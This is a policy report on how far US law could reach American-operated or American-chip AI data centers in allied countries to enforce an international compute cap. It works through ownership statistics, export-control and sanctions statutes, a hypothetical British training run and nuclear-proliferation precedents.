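# Why policing allied AI compute means policing American companies

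## Who owns and runs AI data centers outside the United States

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers that draw megawatts of electricity. Governments that want some control over AI have taken an interest in compute because it is physical. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, the chips in a data center stay in place, and inspectors can count them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, give the example of a regulator that requires legal checks when a developer's data and code enter a data center.

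An AI limit is an agreed international restriction on AI, such as a cap on the compute used to train a single model. No binding AI limit exists, so the evidence about how enforcement might go comes from export controls, sanctions and court orders. Allies that sought nuclear weapons did so mainly through state programs, so Washington had to stop another government. A large AI training run in an allied country might instead take place in a building that Microsoft runs, on chips that Nvidia designed. If that run broke an AI limit, Washington would first contact those two American companies.

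Any such training run involves several parties. The host state is the country where the data center is located. The operator runs the data center or sells cloud services from it. The chip supplier designs and sells the processors. The developer owns the model but often none of the equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent nearly all of their compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Operators rent too, including the hyperscalers. These are mainly the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and Meta, which has no cloud division but is included because of the size of its data centers. Only 60% of hyperscale capacity is in facilities that the hyperscalers built and own, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, reported by Oladimeji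 (2026) in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity*.

In this report, an ally is a country that has a defense treaty with the United States. The allies are the NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and a few others. A partner, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Singapore, cooperates closely with the United States without a defense treaty. The locations of data centers don't match this distinction very well. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center Locations* (2026) includes only one European location, Dublin, among the world's twenty largest hyperscale markets, and Ireland is not in NATO.

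### Territory, operator and chip

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels at which a country can control compute: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips.

A data center can be in one country while its operator and chip vendor are based in others. A data center in Sweden that Microsoft runs on Nvidia chips is Swedish by location but American by operator and chip vendor. If a French company runs a data center in France on Nvidia chips, only the chips are American. The government at each level has a different kind of power. The host state can send the police or cut the electricity. The operator's home state can give orders to the company by claiming nationality jurisdiction, which is a state's authority over its own citizens and companies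 wherever they act. The chip vendor's home state can block the next shipment.

None of this amounts to control by itself. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) also distinguish where companies have their headquarters from where the work happens, and find that the two can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities and has a company in one. The report warns that neither a headquarters nor local activity is enough to establish that a government is in control.

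Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied the public cloud, meaning data centers that rent out computing on demand to anyone. They covered nine providers with about 70% of the global market: three American, three Chinese and three European. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a news report on the study, these companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centers, and 132 of the regions offered AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. AI compute looks fairly dispersed by location, since 84 of the 132 regions are outside the United States and China. It is much less dispersed by ownership, because only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions owned by a domestic cloud company. The sample exaggerates this somewhat because it omits small local providers.

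Counting regions is also a crude way to measure compute, because a region with a few old chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones. The earlier census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, from October 2023, recorded which types of graphics processing unit (GPU, the most common kind of AI chip) customers could rent in each region. Nvidia's H100, the strongest at the time, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret, but the experts the researchers interviewed generally expected American regions to have more of any given type. The UAE had three cloud regions, none with GPUs. Saudi Arabia had GPUs in one of its two regions, and they were a model from 2017. American companies have therefore built nearly all the AI compute they now run in the Gulf since that census.

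### Who operates the data centers

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the second level. The researchers searched 193 countries for data center projects outside the United States and found 775 in 123 countries, with a combined $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The projects include data centers, supercomputers and cloud services, and some entries cover a whole campus. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements of 2025.

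For each country, the researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", giving examples such as supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies. They took their information from the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, not from the AI-written summaries. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched by hand. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. The researchers listed companies to treat as operators by default, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Equinix from the United States, Huawei and Alibaba from China, and Orange and OVH from France, and then checked each appearance individually.

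The appendix to Richardson and colleagues' preprint breaks down the results as follows. "Value" is the reported investment, which stands in for compute because few projects disclose their chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
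| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the total reported value. The average American-operated project is worth about four times as much as the average of all the others, though this ratio is rough because many entries have no reported value. For an AI limit, value matters more than the number of projects, because a cap on training would concern the few sites large enough for a frontier model. A hundred small government data centers could all be under local control without making much difference.

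The American share is larger still if one counts every role, including owner, funder and hardware supplier. Richardson and colleagues find that American companies have some role in 27% of all projects, representing 68% of total value, and in 41% of AI projects, representing 93% of AI project value. American companies operate projects representing only 56% of AI project value. In the remaining projects where they have a role, which represent more than a third of AI project value, they supply, finance or own something, but the operator is another party or can't be identified. In every AI project where the sources named the GPUs, the GPUs were American-designed. The US government has a direct sponsoring role in only 0.8% of all projects.

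The main weakness in these figures is that the researchers could not identify the operators for 36% of the value, partly because the dataset includes planned data centers that had not yet announced an operator. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of value is 48/64, or 75%. For AI projects it is 56/75, also 75%. These are reasonable estimates of the overall share only if the unidentified operators resemble the identified ones, which they may not. The big American companies were on the default list and tend to publicize their investments, so an unidentified operator is perhaps less likely to be one of them. Richardson and colleagues, however, suggest that their 48% may be too low for data centers already in service.

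Because some operators are unidentified, it is safer to give the American share as a range. American companies operate 48% of the value of all data centers in the dataset if none of the unidentified operators is American, and 84% if all of them are. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%. American companies therefore operate most of the AI value in the dataset, regardless of who the unidentified operators are. They probably also operate most of the value of data centers in general, though this is not certain.

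The data has other problems besides the missing names. The search prompt asked about sovereign projects, so it may have turned up government-backed projects more readily than ordinary expansions by Amazon or Google. The same investment buys different amounts of compute in different countries. Whether a project counted as an AI project depended on the wording of press reports. The operator category also combines companies with different powers. Microsoft can see and stop a customer's job on its own servers, whereas Equinix mostly leases space and power to companies that bring their own servers, and might only be able to stop a job by switching off the electricity.

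### From 48% abroad to 76% of the world

The number from this study that travels best is a different one, the estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. Richardson and colleagues arrive at it by adding the compute on American soil, which they put at 54% of the total, to the American-operated share of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

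With the 56% operator share for AI projects, the sum is 80%. Both figures are rough, and missing data on Chinese investment could make the estimate too high.

The 54% figure is weak evidence for a claim about AI. It comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* and is a share of the electrical capacity of hyperscale companies' data centers at the end of 2024. Because capacity is measured in megawatts, a megawatt of email servers counts as much as a megawatt of AI chips. The figure also leaves out about half of the world's data center capacity, since hyperscalers account for only 48% of it by the count that Oladimeji reports. The share has changed little since 2024. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts it at 55% for the third quarter of 2025.

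About three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters was in the United States in May 2025, and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where they go next. Using these records, Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's release, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

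The next table shows how these alternatives change the sum. In it, 75% is both the share of GPU cluster performance located in the United States and the American share of overseas value with a known operator, which are separate measures.

| Assumptions | On US soil | Abroad with an American operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% on US soil, 48% of the rest (the published estimate) | 54% | 22% | 76% |
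| 54% on US soil, 75% of the rest | 54% | 35% | 89% |
| 75% on US soil, 48% of the rest | 75% | 12% | 87% |
| 75% on US soil, 75% of the rest | 75% | 19% | 94% |
| 72% on US soil, none of China's 10%, 48% of the remaining 18% | 72% | 9% | 81% |

Anyone interested in allies should ignore the last column. In the published estimate 54 of the 76 points are data centers in places like Virginia and Oregon, which American law covers in any case. Move the share on American soil up to 75% and the total rises by eleven points, yet the part abroad, the only part that could stand in an allied country, falls from 22% of world compute to 12%. The global figure would come close to 100% if nearly all compute were in the United States, and it would then say nothing about allies at all. (Compute at home is not irrelevant to them. An allied developer can rent it remotely, and a breach on a rented cluster in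 Texas would be an easy case for Washington.)

China skews the calculation in the opposite direction. The formula applies the 48% to all compute abroad, including China's, but that figure comes from a sample with few Chinese projects. If American companies run nothing in China, the figures in the table's last row are closer to the truth. By those figures, all the countries other than the United States and China, including Japan, Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and Malaysia, together account for 18% of the AI compute added since 2022, and American companies operate roughly half of that.

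### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself, while all Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 71% was still Epoch's latest ownership figure in late November 2026.

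These are estimates, since the companies rarely disclose what they buy. Nvidia has told investors that around half of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending. It counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to the company that designed them. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into a number of H100s based on its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic, which is only loosely related to how useful the chip is for a particular job.

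Ownership here is defined informally. Rented compute counts toward the cloud company, not the developer renting it, and Epoch AI sometimes credits a technology company with chips that it owns jointly with investors. This definition is convenient for enforcement because it tends to identify the company that can shut the chips off. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that foreign governments support in the national interest. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but by this definition companies seem to own most of them and states only a few, which casts some doubt on the label.

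Epoch's ownership data cannot be used to test a claim about allied countries, because Epoch does not track where each owner's chips are. Combining total ownership with total location does not solve the problem. If the five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute and 72% of AI compute is in the United States, the hyperscalers could own none of the 28% that is abroad, or all of it. Neither extreme is realistic, but the totals are consistent with both. Only a count by site, such as the one Richardson and colleagues attempted, can narrow the range.

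Some of the remaining 29% is within American reach. Besides the Chinese companies, it includes Elon Musk's xAI and the "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that specialize in AI. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is American. Others, such as Nebius and Nscale, are based in Europe and could be foreign operators at the second level, with Nvidia chips at the third.

At the third level, American dominance is clear. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute and Google and Amazon for much of the remainder, with a small but growing share for Huawei, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The American companies design and sell their chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all the leading ones.

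### How much of this is in allied countries

Going by the evidence above, American companies do not run most of the data center projects in allied countries and the Gulf, though discussions of enforcement against allies often assume they do. They probably do account for most of the investment value, and this is more certain for AI projects than for data centers in general. But the percentages above cover the whole world outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues' published totals combine 123 countries, including Russia and China, and give no separate figures for treaty allies or partners. Their dataset lists each project's host country and operator nationality, so those figures could be calculated.

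Geography offers some hints about the American share among allies. Counting only value with a known American or Chinese operator, American companies accounted for all of it in 26 countries and Chinese companies for all of it in 8. American companies were common in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, while Chinese operators clustered in Africa and South Asia. This suggests that the American share among allies is higher than the pooled 48%. But some of the largest sums without a known American operator are in places with close ties to Washington, including more than $10 billion each in South Korea and Taiwan. These could lower the allied figure a lot, or hardly at all if the operators turn out to be American.

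The number of cloud regions outside the United States and China is a poor substitute for the number in allied countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 52 GPU-equipped cloud regions outside those two countries in 2023. Of these, 23 were in Japan, South Korea, Australia or NATO members (counting Sweden, which joined the next year). Singapore, a partner but not an ally, had five, more than any single ally, and Hong Kong had three. The count includes the Chinese cloud companies' overseas regions, and American companies did not run all of the 23 in allied countries.

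The evidence for the Gulf is even thinner. Saudi Arabia was one of five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators, and in such countries the Americans usually had the larger share of value. The study has no separate total for the UAE, and its data stop before the biggest projects in either country. The claim about the Gulf therefore depends on the individual agreements of 2025 and 2026, in which a local company may own the site and an American company may run it.

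After a breach, it would matter a good deal whether an American company runs the data center or only supplies it. An American operator could, if ordered, shut down machines that are already running. A chip supplier could do much less, because refusing the next shipment leaves the installed chips running, possibly for years. This is Richardson and colleagues' main argument for treating operators as a second lever alongside export controls. They add that claiming jurisdiction does not guarantee control. The host state has a claim too, on the older and more familiar ground that the building is on its territory. If the two claims conflict, the outcome depends on the company's cooperation, any agreement between the governments, and which government can enforce its orders.

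## Which US laws reach an American company's data center abroad

Even with nationality jurisdiction, an official needs a statute that authorizes giving Microsoft or Amazon an order. An agreement to limit AI might not provide that authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not enforceable in American courts unless Congress passes legislation to carry it out or the treaty's own terms give it that effect. Without new legislation, Washington would have to use its existing powers, most of which Congress wrote to keep goods away from adversaries and to put pressure on hostile governments.

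### Where American statutes stop

Unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States, even when the defendant is American. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on employment discrimination did not cover an American citizen who had worked in Saudi Arabia for an American company. Congress amended the law the same year to cover Americans working abroad for American employers or for foreign companies they control.

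Two later cases made the test stricter. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued under American securities law, alleging that a Florida subsidiary had inflated its accounts. The Court rejected the suit and told lower courts to stop guessing what Congress would have wanted. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court first looks for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it asks what the statute focuses on, and the case can go ahead only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

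Suppose Congress banned training runs above a certain size without mentioning location. Applying the ban to a run in Britain would probably fail the first step. The government could argue at the second step that the law focuses on the company's decision to train, which executives made in Seattle, and it might win or lose. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a phrase such as "wherever located", and the export control statute already contains that kind of language.

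### Export controls that follow the chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) requires the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of certain items, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. *Sec. 4819* (2019) of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for "a person" to violate one of those rules, an order or the terms of a license, or to cause someone else to do so. A British company that owns Nvidia chips can therefore break American law in Britain even if it has no American shareholders.

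Chips can go from Taiwan to a data center in an allied country without passing through the United States, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still covers them with the foreign direct product rule. According to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under American export rules if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. An Nvidia chip qualifies easily, since American engineers design it with American software and TSMC makes it partly with American machines. For advanced AI chips the rule applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

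The rule puts a chip under American jurisdiction, but many transactions still don't require an export license. Morrison Foerster lists the destinations for which BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips: three groups of countries that raise security concerns, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Britain is not on the list, so an ordinary shipment there needs no license.

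BIS uses license conditions to control what happens to chips after delivery. It can require the buyer to report on its customers, keep certain people out of the building or get approval before reselling. BIS can set these conditions only when an export needs a license, so it can set them for a data center in the UAE but not for one in Britain. The closest allies buy chips on the easiest terms, so this form of American control is weakest in those countries.

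Under the U.S. Code, a willful violation of export controls can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $1 billion cluster of chips, twice the value would be $2 billion. BIS can also bar a violator from receiving controlled items, and losing access to AI chips would probably hurt a hyperscaler more than the fine.

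US export law covers chips more clearly than cloud services. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* defines exporting as sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A customer who rents time on a chip in London does neither. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power is a service and so generally falls outside its rules. Yet cloud services are easier to control in practice. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that a government can choose which country a chip first goes to but has no direct control over where it goes afterward, while a cloud company can restrict access by geography or jurisdiction.

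### Limits on what Americans may support

ECRA also lets the President control the activities of "United States persons, wherever located", even when no item crosses a border. The activities must relate to a subject on a short list, which includes nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Violations carry the same penalties as an illegal shipment.

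BIS has read this list broadly. In October 2022 it restricted Americans from helping to develop or produce advanced chips at certain factories in China, reasoning that the chips could end up in weapons programs. American citizens who worked for Chinese companies also had to comply. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might need a license to train a model for a Chinese company if they knew the model would serve a weapons program or military intelligence.

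Training a large model is not on the list. To stop a commercial run in Britain under this power, BIS would have to link it to weapons or to a security service, which would be hard to justify for most commercial models. Congress could add training above an agreed AI limit to the list, which might be the most direct way to impose a cap on American operators.

Even then the power would cover only part of a hyperscaler. For these purposes, a United States person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated in Britain does not qualify. The omission is deliberate, since ECRA's ban on joining certain foreign boycotts does cover foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls.

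### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property, including its use, if a foreign country or foreign national has any interest in it and either the property or the person dealing in it is subject to American jurisdiction. He can also require people to keep records and hand them over. The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as under ECRA.

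These powers are broad and, unlike ECRA's, plainly extend to services, but they have some odd limits. If an American company trains its own model in a data center that it owns directly, there may be no foreign interest in the property, and the threat may not come from abroad. A British developer or a British subsidiary would supply the foreign interest. IEEPA also bars the President from regulating the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A cloud customer could argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are informational materials too, but it is uncertain how a court would rule.

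IEEPA does not specify whether foreign subsidiaries are subject to American jurisdiction, so sanctions programs have treated them differently. Most programs bind only American companies and their foreign branches. The main exception is the Iran program, which since 2012 has also covered foreign companies that an American company owns or controls. This means the American company holds at least half the shares or a majority of the board seats, or otherwise directs the business. If the subsidiary breaks the rules, the American parent pays the civil fine. This is a useful model for an AI limit because the US government can collect from the parent without the help of a foreign court.

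### Branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures

A foreign branch is part of the company itself, so an order to the company also binds the branch, and the company is in violation if the branch disobeys.

A subsidiary is a separate legal person under the host state's law, even if the American parent owns every share, and its directors owe their duties to the subsidiary under that law. When an American statute doesn't cover the subsidiary, Washington can still order the parent to use its power over it by voting its shares, replacing its directors or cutting off software and staff. Hyperscalers usually hold their foreign data centers through subsidiaries, so enforcement would normally work this way.

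In a joint venture, the American company shares ownership with a partner, often a local one, and may need the partner's consent to shut anything down. A company's percentage of the shares doesn't always show whether it can stop a training run. A hyperscaler that owns 20% of a venture and runs its servers under contract may be able to, while an investor with 60% and no access to the machines may not. The Iran rules would cover the investor because of its stake, but would cover the hyperscaler only if its contract gave it control of the business.

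### A training run in Britain

Suppose that the United States and Britain have both signed an agreement capping AI training compute, but Congress has passed no law to carry it out. A British developer is renting a large cluster near London from the British subsidiary of an American hyperscaler, for a training run that will pass the cap in three weeks. Suppose also that the British government refuses to stop the run. If it were willing, it could use an existing law or pass a new one, and Washington would have little to do.

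| What Washington wants | Existing power | Who receives the order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new chips | ECRA: a new license requirement for the developer, the data center or Britain as a whole | Nvidia and anyone who reships its chips | The installed chips keep running |
| Get reports | IEEPA's record-keeping power, or an ECRA investigation | The American parent | British privacy law and customer contracts may protect the records |
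| Cut off the developer | IEEPA sanctions on the developer | The parent, plus the subsidiary if the order covers controlled companies | The President must treat an ally's company as part of a foreign threat |
| Cap the use of the chips | No cap exists; BIS or the President would have to write one | The subsidiary that holds the chips, or its parent | Nobody has tested either power for this purpose |

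BIS could most easily stop shipments of new chips. It can tell a supplier by letter that certain shipments now need a license, as it did in August 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales to China. But this wouldn't stop the run near London, which doesn't need new chips.

Reports would also be fairly easy to get, at least if the records are on the parent company's systems. The parent could report how many chips the customer is renting and since when. The CLOUD Act covers American warrants for data that cloud companies store abroad, but it is for criminal investigations, and the information needed here is closer to billing records.

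Sanctions could cut the developer off from the data center. The parent and its American employees would have to stop dealing with the developer, and they could not approve or help with the subsidiary's business with it. If the subsidiary depends on software and engineers in the United States, it might be unable to serve the developer even if the order did not cover the subsidiary. But sanctions would typically also freeze the developer's American assets and cut off its dealings with American banks and customers, even if the government only wanted to stop one job.

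A cap on use would be better aimed, and BIS could plausibly write one under ECRA. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires a license for certain uses of AI chips by Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explain that it applies when a data center changes from a permitted use to a restricted one, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. BIS could write a similar rule for training runs above the cap. Starting such a run would then count as an in-country transfer, the subsidiary would need a license, and BIS would refuse it. The rule would apply even though the subsidiary is British, because it would attach to the chips. ECRA's stated purposes include fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations", so a rule based on an AI limit would have a stronger legal basis than one Washington devised alone.

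This would work better for the next training run than for the one under way. If the developer started training before BIS issued the rule, it is hard to argue that the use of the chips has changed. BIS faced the same problem in November, and gave data centers that were already serving the restricted customers 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threatens the supply of future chips, but the run in this example will pass the cap in three weeks.

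An IEEPA order could be faster. The President could bar American companies and the companies they own or control from providing compute for any run above the cap. If the data center were a branch, the order would bind its operator directly. Since it is a British subsidiary, the order would have to copy the Iran program's language on control and make the parent liable for any violation. The parent would then have a strong reason to shut the job down, possibly remotely from the United States.

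Britain could still tell the subsidiary to keep the run going. It has a blocking law, which lets it forbid companies in Britain to obey certain foreign orders. American officials can fine the parent, prosecute its executives and cut off its chips, but they can't enter the data center near London. The company would have to decide which government it was more afraid to disobey, and the American penalties would come only after it had disobeyed American orders.

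### Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

All of this assumes that the hyperscaler knows its customer's run is about to pass the cap. Much of the thinking on that question goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that governments regulate AI partly through the companies that supply compute. These companies would secure their customers' models and their own infrastructure, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify that customers follow the rules, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service.

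Heim and colleagues argue that providers can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. For billing and maintenance they already know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and the pattern of activity helps to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. The amount of compute is then roughly:

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

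A cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second. It would reach a cap of 10^26 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they have run, and can estimate the percentage of peak speed they achieve. A rough estimate is enough, since an error of a quarter moves the date by a couple of weeks. If a developer split the run between two providers, neither could calculate the total alone, so someone would have to combine their records.

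*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who use large amounts of compute, much as banks identify account holders, and noted that Microsoft had proposed something similar. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines under IEEPA. According to *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the rule would have required American cloud companies to establish the identity of each foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models.

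The Commerce Department had not finished its 2024 proposed rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI reporting provisions in January 2025. The 2026 remote access rule restores part of the enforcement role for data center operators, who must now consider whether their large customers have ties to China or other restricted countries. Neither rule would require a cloud company to stop a British developer from exceeding a compute cap, though under the 2024 proposal Washington would at least have learned that the developer was a customer.

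### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on the most advanced AI models that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

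Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to capping compute. It would let the regulator require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is the most obvious input. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, although most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

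Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions compute abroad. The bills mainly cover developers, which could either extend or limit their reach abroad. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers into tiers by revenue and spending, with the top tier starting at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Because such a test is based on the company's finances, an American developer would not leave its tier by renting chips in London. But a court would still ask whether Congress meant the developer's duties to apply to work done there. The British developer in the example might not be covered at all unless it released its model in the United States, and a developer's duties alone would not require its American cloud provider to enforce them.

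The White House accord of September 29, 2026 does even less to reach data centers abroad. Six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), and the coverage of it mentions no commitment about data centers abroad. In December, Reuters named the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list does not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, any of which could be running the cluster near London.

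## Allies that sought nuclear weapons: France, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and India's Tarapur reactors

The United States has tried before to stop friendly countries from acquiring a dangerous technology. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, France, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan all worked on nuclear weapons while relying on American protection or support. In all four, the government ran the program. India had no defense treaty with the United States, and relations were often cool. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, while two American-built reactors at Tarapur ran on American fuel.

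Most of these programs depended on plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. The plutonium can go into power station fuel or into a bomb, so a government that wants such a plant can always give a peaceful reason for it.

### France and Israel

The CEA, a state atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle founded in 1945, ran France's program. It built the reactors and the reprocessing plant at Marcoule that produced plutonium for the first French test, in February 1960. American companies supplied none of these facilities, so the US government had no shipments to block.

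The US government could withhold computers, though, and in the mid-1960s it refused export licenses for large American machines that the CEA wanted for its work on a hydrogen bomb. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, and the refusal helped persuade de Gaulle's government to launch Plan Calcul, a state program to build up a French computer industry. American policy was also inconsistent, since Boeing was supplying the tankers that refueled France's nuclear bombers. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reports that by November 1975 France was asking Washington for missile technology and a CDC 7600, a mainframe from the American company Control Data. That request gave Washington some influence over France just when it needed French help with South Korea.

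Israel, which is a partner rather than an ally, got its reactor at Dimona and the underground reprocessing plant beside it from France. An American company had supplied only a small research reactor at another site. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that American support for Israel would be in jeopardy if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Israel then allowed American inspectors in, but on restrictive terms. Habib and Lord (1975) recalled in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, that the United States eventually gave up the inspections "rather than remain in any way associated" with the reactor's use.

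### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

President Park Chung-hee began to doubt American protection after the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. By 1975 the Agency for Defense Development, part of the defense ministry, was running a secret weapons program called Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes the program using a declassified CIA report. About fifty people were designing a nuclear warhead, without much success, and by 1976 more than 250 were working on a missile.

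In January 1972, Choi and Lee write, South Korea approached two American companies, Skelly Oil and Nuclear Fuel Services, and Mitsubishi Oil of Japan about reprocessing technology. The US government objected and stopped the American companies, but by May South Korea was talking to France's CEA. In April 1975 it signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with a subsidiary of the French company Saint-Gobain. Washington also blocked the sale of a Lockheed plant for making rocket propellant, but South Korea continued its missile program with technology bought from a French company.

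South Korea's ambassador argued that the small reprocessing plant could not make enough plutonium for weapons. The Americans replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could produce 20 kilograms, enough for about three bombs of the type that destroyed Nagasaki (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). The ambassador called this point "devastating".

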